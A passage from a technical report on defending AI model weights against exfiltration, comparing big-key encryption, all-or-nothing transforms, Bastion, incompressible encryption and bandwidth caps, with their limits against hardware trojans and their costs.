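The table ranks the measures by which of the argument's five premises they break. Removing the ciphertext comes first because it makes every leaked key useless, whichever chip the trojan is in. Measures that keep a complete key away from any one suspect chip come next. Measures that only make the leaked key less likely to match the stolen file are weaker, because a patient thief can collect more keys or files.

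| Measure | Premise it breaks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights only in sealed devices | No ciphertext outside for a thief to copy | RAND knew of no such device in 2024 |
| Two layers with keys in different suppliers' chips | No single chip has both keys | Suppliers may share a foundry |
| Strict limits on suppliers | No trojan where the key appears | Impractical for most accelerators |
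| Splitting the unwrapping key, as in Myst | No single chip has that key | Data key still reaches another machine |
| Trojan-resilient circuits | No single untrusted chip has the key | Slow, and cover only digital trojans |
| Separate keys for each device | A leaked key matches only part of the file | Weak if every chip has a trojan |
| Re-encrypting under new keys | A leaked key may not match the stolen file | Trojans can keep old keys |
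| Re-wrapping data keys | None, if the data key leaks | Leaves the data key unchanged |

Two layers of encryption are the best place to start for an owner who has to use accelerators it can't fully trust. The technology exists, and the second device can be simple enough to inspect. A separate key for each accelerator is worth adding, with a module like Myst to protect the key that unwraps them. Frequent re-encryption should come later, and only once the owner knows where all the old copies are.

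## Making the secret too large to leak

An owner could also try to make the key too large to leak. Cryptographers have designed encryption schemes with keys the size of a hard drive, and a slow channel couldn't carry a key that large. Large keys don't stop a trojan in the chip that decrypts the weights, because that chip still uses a short key derived from the large one. Methods that make an incomplete copy of the ciphertext useless are more promising, at least where the owner limits how fast data can leave.

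### Shamir's suggestion

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, suggested making secrets bigger at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in February 2013. He was on a panel with Whitfield Diffie, Ron Rivest and Dan Boneh, according to the University of Bristol cryptography group's *RSA Conference 2013* (2013). *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) quotes his remarks. Shamir assumed that undetectable malware was already inside the computer, but that it had only a very narrow connection to the outside world. He therefore wanted "all the small data to become big data". For example, he would keep Coca-Cola's secret in a one-terabyte file instead of a one-kilobyte file.

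Rivest asked what would stop the malware from compressing the file, according to Infowarrior's *Prepare for 'post-crypto world', warns godfather of encryption*, a press report reposted to a mailing list. If the owner pads the recipe with zeros, the malware can strip them out. Random padding won't compress, but the malware can find the recipe and ignore the rest. The extra size helps only if a thief needs nearly all of the file to learn the secret.

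Weights are large even without padding, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes using their size to defend them. The difficulty is encrypting them without creating a small secret that is just as useful to an attacker.

### The bounded-retrieval model

In 2006, Giovanni Di Crescenzo and colleagues, and independently Stefan Dziembowski, modelled this kind of defence mathematically. In the bounded-retrieval model, malware can read the whole secret and calculate anything from it, but can send out at most ℓ bits in total, so the owner makes the secret much longer than ℓ.

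A terabyte key would be impractical if every decryption had to read all of it. *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, a 2009 survey by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, therefore adds a requirement called locality, which means that honest users read only a small part of the key each time. Ideally, the large key takes more storage but adds almost no other overhead.

The limit ℓ applies to the total amount leaked, so whether a leak reaches it depends on both its speed and its duration. Under RAND's example cap of 50 gigabytes a year, malware would need two years to leak 100 gigabytes, a tenth of a one-terabyte key. A channel of 1 kilobit per second would need about 25 years to leak the same amount.

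### How big-key encryption works

Bellare and colleagues designed a practical version for ordinary symmetric encryption. The sender and the recipient share a random key **K** of k bits, which might be a terabyte. To encrypt a file, the sender's software does the following:

1. It picks a short random value R, of perhaps 256 bits.
2. It applies a hash function to R to choose p random positions in **K**. Each position is called a probe.
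3. It reads the bits at those positions and joins them into a string J.
4. It hashes R and J together to get a short key, L = H(R ‖ J).
5. It encrypts the file under L with an ordinary cipher such as AES, and stores R beside the ciphertext.

The recipient uses R to find the same positions, reads the same bits and derives the same L.

Someone who has leaked part of **K** will know something about J, but probably not enough to guess all of it. Treating the hash as an ideal random function, Bellare and colleagues proved that the attacker's best chance of guessing J is about

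2^(−p × w(ℓ/k)), where w(λ) = −log₂(1 − H₂⁻¹(1 − λ))

Here H₂⁻¹ is the inverse of the earlier entropy function H₂, taking the smaller of its two possible values, and w is the number of bits of uncertainty each probe adds. In their example, **K** is a terabyte and the malware has leaked a tenth of it. Each probe then adds about 0.55 bits, so 500 probes reduce the attacker's chance to about 2⁻²⁷⁴. Matching the security of a 256-bit key takes 468 probes, whereas an earlier proof would have required 24,954. If half of **K** has leaked, each probe adds only 0.168 bits and the owner needs about 1,500 probes.

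These figures account for malware that does better than copying the first tenth of the key. Bellare and colleagues illustrate this with a 7-bit key and a 4-bit leak. If the malware sends the first four bits, the thief can predict a randomly chosen bit of the key 79 per cent of the time. The malware can do better by using a Hamming code, a set of 16 patterns chosen so that every 7-bit key matches exactly one of them in at least six of its seven bits. It sends the 4-bit number of that pattern, and a thief who guesses from the pattern will be right 87.5 per cent of the time.

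### What happens when the trojan is in the decrypting chip

The proof assumes that all leakage happens before the attacker has seen any ciphertext. Alwen and colleagues explain that any encryption scheme without back-and-forth messages has this limitation. Once R exists, it determines which few hundred bits of **K** matter, so malware with access to R can calculate L and send only that.

This assumption fails when the trojan is in the chip that decrypts the weights, which is the case that matters most here. That chip must have L, and the trojan can leak L as easily as an ordinary data key, so the terabyte key gives no protection. Bellare and colleagues also assume that the encryption code is trustworthy, and they leave open whether big keys can help against code or circuits that an attacker has subverted.

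A big key is more useful against a leak that happens earlier or somewhere else. Suppose malware on a server leaks 50 gigabytes of **K**, and the owner replaces the server without discovering the leak. A model that the owner encrypts afterwards is still safe. Similarly, a trojan in a drive that holds a spare copy of **K** can't select the right bits to send unless someone can give it R. The drive in use during decryption is less safe, because a trojan there could record the 468 bits that the machine reads.

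A big key could also replace the wrapping key that protects many shard keys, so that no 32-byte secret would unlock all of them. But a trojan in the unwrapping device could still leak the shard keys one by one as the device used them.

The owner has to generate **K** from physical randomness. Expanding a 256-bit seed into a terabyte would be much faster, but a trojan could then leak the seed. A noise source producing 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours to generate a terabyte.

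The storage used for a big key can also hold useful data. *Incompressible Encodings* (Moran and Wichs, 2020) shows how to encode data such as a film collection so that the encoded version can serve as the key. Even a thief who has the original films can't compress the encoded version much. An AI company could in principle use its training data this way, though the method relies on public-key operations and would take far more computation than generating random bits.

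### Keys as long as the weights

An owner can encrypt the weights with many short keys so that a trojan in the decrypting chip has to leak more. If every 4 kilobytes of a terabyte model had its own independent 256-bit key, there would be about 244 million keys, totaling 7.8 gigabytes. A trojan leaking 1 kilobit per second would take two years to leak them. Deriving each key from a big key would take 468 reads, so deriving them all would take about 32 hours on a drive doing a million reads per second. A plain list of random keys is much faster to use and gives the same protection against this trojan.

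The extreme case is the one-time pad, a random key K exactly as long as the weights P:

C = P ⊕ K

A thief who has C but no part of K learns nothing about the weights, so H(W | C) = H(W). There is no short key, so a trojan can't reduce the amount it must leak by leaking a key instead of the weights.

This could be useful for the shipped drives that Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers. An owner could put the pad on one drive and C on another, and send them by different couriers on different days, so that a thief would have to copy both. If the owner encrypted the weights in the ordinary way before splitting them, the thief would also need the key. The owner needs twice as many drives and another terabyte or more of random numbers, and can never reuse a pad. This seems a modest burden for a few shipments a year, but the method would be less attractive for daily ones.

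### All-or-nothing transforms

Another approach keeps the key short and makes the thief copy the whole ciphertext. Under ordinary encryption, a thief with the key and a tenth of the file can read a tenth of the weights. *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (Rivest, 1997) showed how to make any incomplete copy unreadable.

Rivest wanted to slow down attackers who guess keys, because US export rules at the time could restrict companies to 40-bit keys. Normally an attacker can test a guess by decrypting one block. If the attacker had to decrypt all million blocks of an eight-megabyte message for every guess, a 40-bit key would be about as hard to find as a 60-bit one.

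The package transform works on the message before encryption. The software picks a random inner key K′ and scrambles each block m_i of the message:

m′_i = m_i ⊕ E_K′(i)

It then hides the inner key in one extra block at the end:

m′_last = K′ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … ⊕ h_s, where h_i = E_K₀(m′_i ⊕ i)

K₀ is a fixed public key, so anyone can calculate every h_i and recover K′, but only if they have all the scrambled blocks. Finally, the software encrypts the scrambled blocks under an ordinary secret key, the outer key.

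If only the outer key leaks, a thief with 99 per cent of the ciphertext can't read any of the weights. But the decrypting chip also has to recover K′, and a trojan there could leak both keys, which together are at most 512 bits, letting the thief decrypt any fragment. The transform therefore protects best against a leak from a chip that handles the outer key but never sees the whole file, such as one in a hardware security module or a key release service.

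Karame, Soriente and colleagues (2014), in *Securing Cloud Data in the New Attacker Model*, proposed a faster scheme called Bastion for owners who divide a file among several cloud providers. It encrypts the file once, giving blocks x_i, and then combines each block with all the others:

y_i = x_i ⊕ T, where T = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_n

The providers store only the y_i. Karame and colleagues report less than 5 per cent overhead, and say that a thief with the key learns nothing without breaking into every provider. In *Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (2019), Kapusta, Rambaud and Memmi found a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that the ciphertext looks random even to someone who has the key, which isn't true of the counter mode normally used for large files. They designed alternatives and proved them secure against a thief who gets everything at some sites and nothing at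 the others.

Bastion is a poor fit for a single facility with a bandwidth cap, because malware there may be able to read every block even if it can't send them all out. The number of blocks is even, so the exclusive-or of all the y_i is T. The malware could send out the 16 bytes of T, the 16-byte starting value of the cipher, and a fragment of the file, which the thief could read once the key leaked. Karame and colleagues don't claim to stop this, since they assume the attacker never reaches all the servers.

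### Incompressible encryption

*Incompressible Cryptography* (Guan, Wichs and Zhandry, 2022) aims to stop this kind of summary. It defines security with a game. The attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them. The attacker can study the whole ciphertext with as much memory as it likes, but must then discard everything except a summary somewhat smaller than the ciphertext. The attacker gets the secret key only after that. The scheme is secure if the attacker still can't tell which message was encrypted.

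Ordinary envelope encryption fails this test because a thief can keep the wrapped data key and the first few kilobytes of ciphertext, then decrypt those kilobytes once the wrapping key leaks.

Their simpler scheme adds a very large random string R to the ciphertext. To encrypt a short message m, the software picks short random strings s and t and calculates

z = Extract(R; s) ⊕ t ⊕ m

It sends R and z openly and encrypts s and t with a special form of public-key encryption. The function Extract condenses R into a short string. If a thief has kept too little information about R, this string looks random even to someone who knows s, so it hides m. Guan and colleagues describe their approach as the reverse of big-key encryption because it makes the ciphertext huge and ideally keeps the key small.

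An owner could use this scheme to protect a data key, with a terabyte of random data as R. But a trojan in the chip that recovers the data key could leak that key, and the thief would then not need R. The security game gives the attacker the long-term secret key, but not the values a chip calculates from that key and the complete ciphertext.

| Method | What the thief may have | What a trojan could leak to defeat it |
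|---|---|---|
| Big-key encryption | Part of the big key, leaked before the thief sees the ciphertext | The short key derived for the file |
| Package transform | The outer key and an incomplete copy | The outer key and the inner key |
| Bastion | The key and the data from some of the providers | The key, T and the cipher's starting value |
| Incompressible encryption of a data key | The long-term key and a small summary of the ciphertext | The data key |
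| One-time pad | The whole ciphertext | Only the pad or the weights, both of which are large |

### Adding an outbound bandwidth cap

These methods complement an outbound bandwidth cap. The cap keeps the thief's copy incomplete, and the package transform makes an incomplete copy useless. Under RAND's example cap, a thief who had copied ciphertext for a year would have 5 per cent of the file. A leaked key would reveal that 5 per cent of the weights under ordinary encryption, but leaking the outer key would reveal nothing if a package transform had been used.

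The transform also makes re-encryption far more useful. If the owner repackages the weights with new keys, the thief's old fragments can't be combined with the new ones, so the thief has to start over. This could help even where the cap is high. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out that a public service can't set its cap below the amount of data its customers need. Under the paper's example cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy a 1.5-terabyte model in 15 days. If the owner repackaged the model every day, the thief would never have more than about 7 per cent of any version.

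The owner should package the model as one piece. If it were split into 96 separate packages, a thief with room for 5 per cent of the model could take four of them whole. In *Multi Instance Randomness* (2023), Guan, Wichs and Zhandry consider an attacker who can store only 1 per cent of a large number of ciphertexts. They aim to guarantee, at best, that this attacker learns no more than about 1 per cent of the messages, since it can always store a few ciphertexts whole. Owners with several sites should package each site's copy separately, so that a thief can't combine pieces from different sites.

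These measures don't help if a complete copy is in a backup outside the cap, or if the thief can send the leaked key back to malware inside the facility. The malware could decrypt the weights and send them out piece by piece. Those pieces would still fit together after the owner repackaged the file, because the weights wouldn't have changed.

### Costs and availability

Big-key encryption needs a terabyte of storage wherever the owner decrypts the weights, but it barely slows loading them. If each read from a solid-state drive takes a tenth of a millisecond, the 468 reads for one file take less than 50 milliseconds, and the reads for all 96 files of a model like Kimi K3 would take about 4.5 seconds. Bellare and Dai (2017) identify these reads as the main source of delay and reduce their number by reading a block of the key at each position instead of a single bit.

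Rivest estimates that the package transform makes encryption and decryption take about three times as long. At Ascend-CC's speed, an accelerator would need about 12 seconds instead of four to decrypt a 24-gigabyte share. Unpacking and repackaging a whole 1.5-terabyte model at this slower rate would take about 25 minutes, which is manageable once a day. The bigger drawback is that one damaged block is likely to ruin the entire file, so the owner would need good error correction and reliable backups.

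Incompressible encryption is much further from practical use with whole models. Guan and colleagues' scheme for large messages produces a ciphertext only slightly longer than the message, but it needs a secret key at least as large as the message. It also relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow for this purpose. *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions* (2022) presents a version that relies on weaker assumptions.

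Decryption in any incompressible scheme with such compact ciphertext needs about as much working memory as the message takes up. If the recipient could start producing plaintext early, a thief could keep only the beginning of the ciphertext and do the same. The memory requirement might not be a serious problem for an accelerator like Ascend-CC, which already loads its whole share of the ciphertext before decrypting it. It would be harder to meet for a CPU that passes the weights along in small portions.

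Storage companies have had all-or-nothing transforms for years. IBM's Cloud Object Storage has used one when dividing data among storage sites. NetApp distributes open-source code for Rivest's transform with one of its storage packages, though the product may not use it. The accelerator designs described earlier use ordinary short keys, and the slots in Caliptra's vault are far too small for a big key. Rivest's transform is the easiest of these methods to add, because software can apply it before ordinary encryption and undo it after decryption without changing the cipher hardware.
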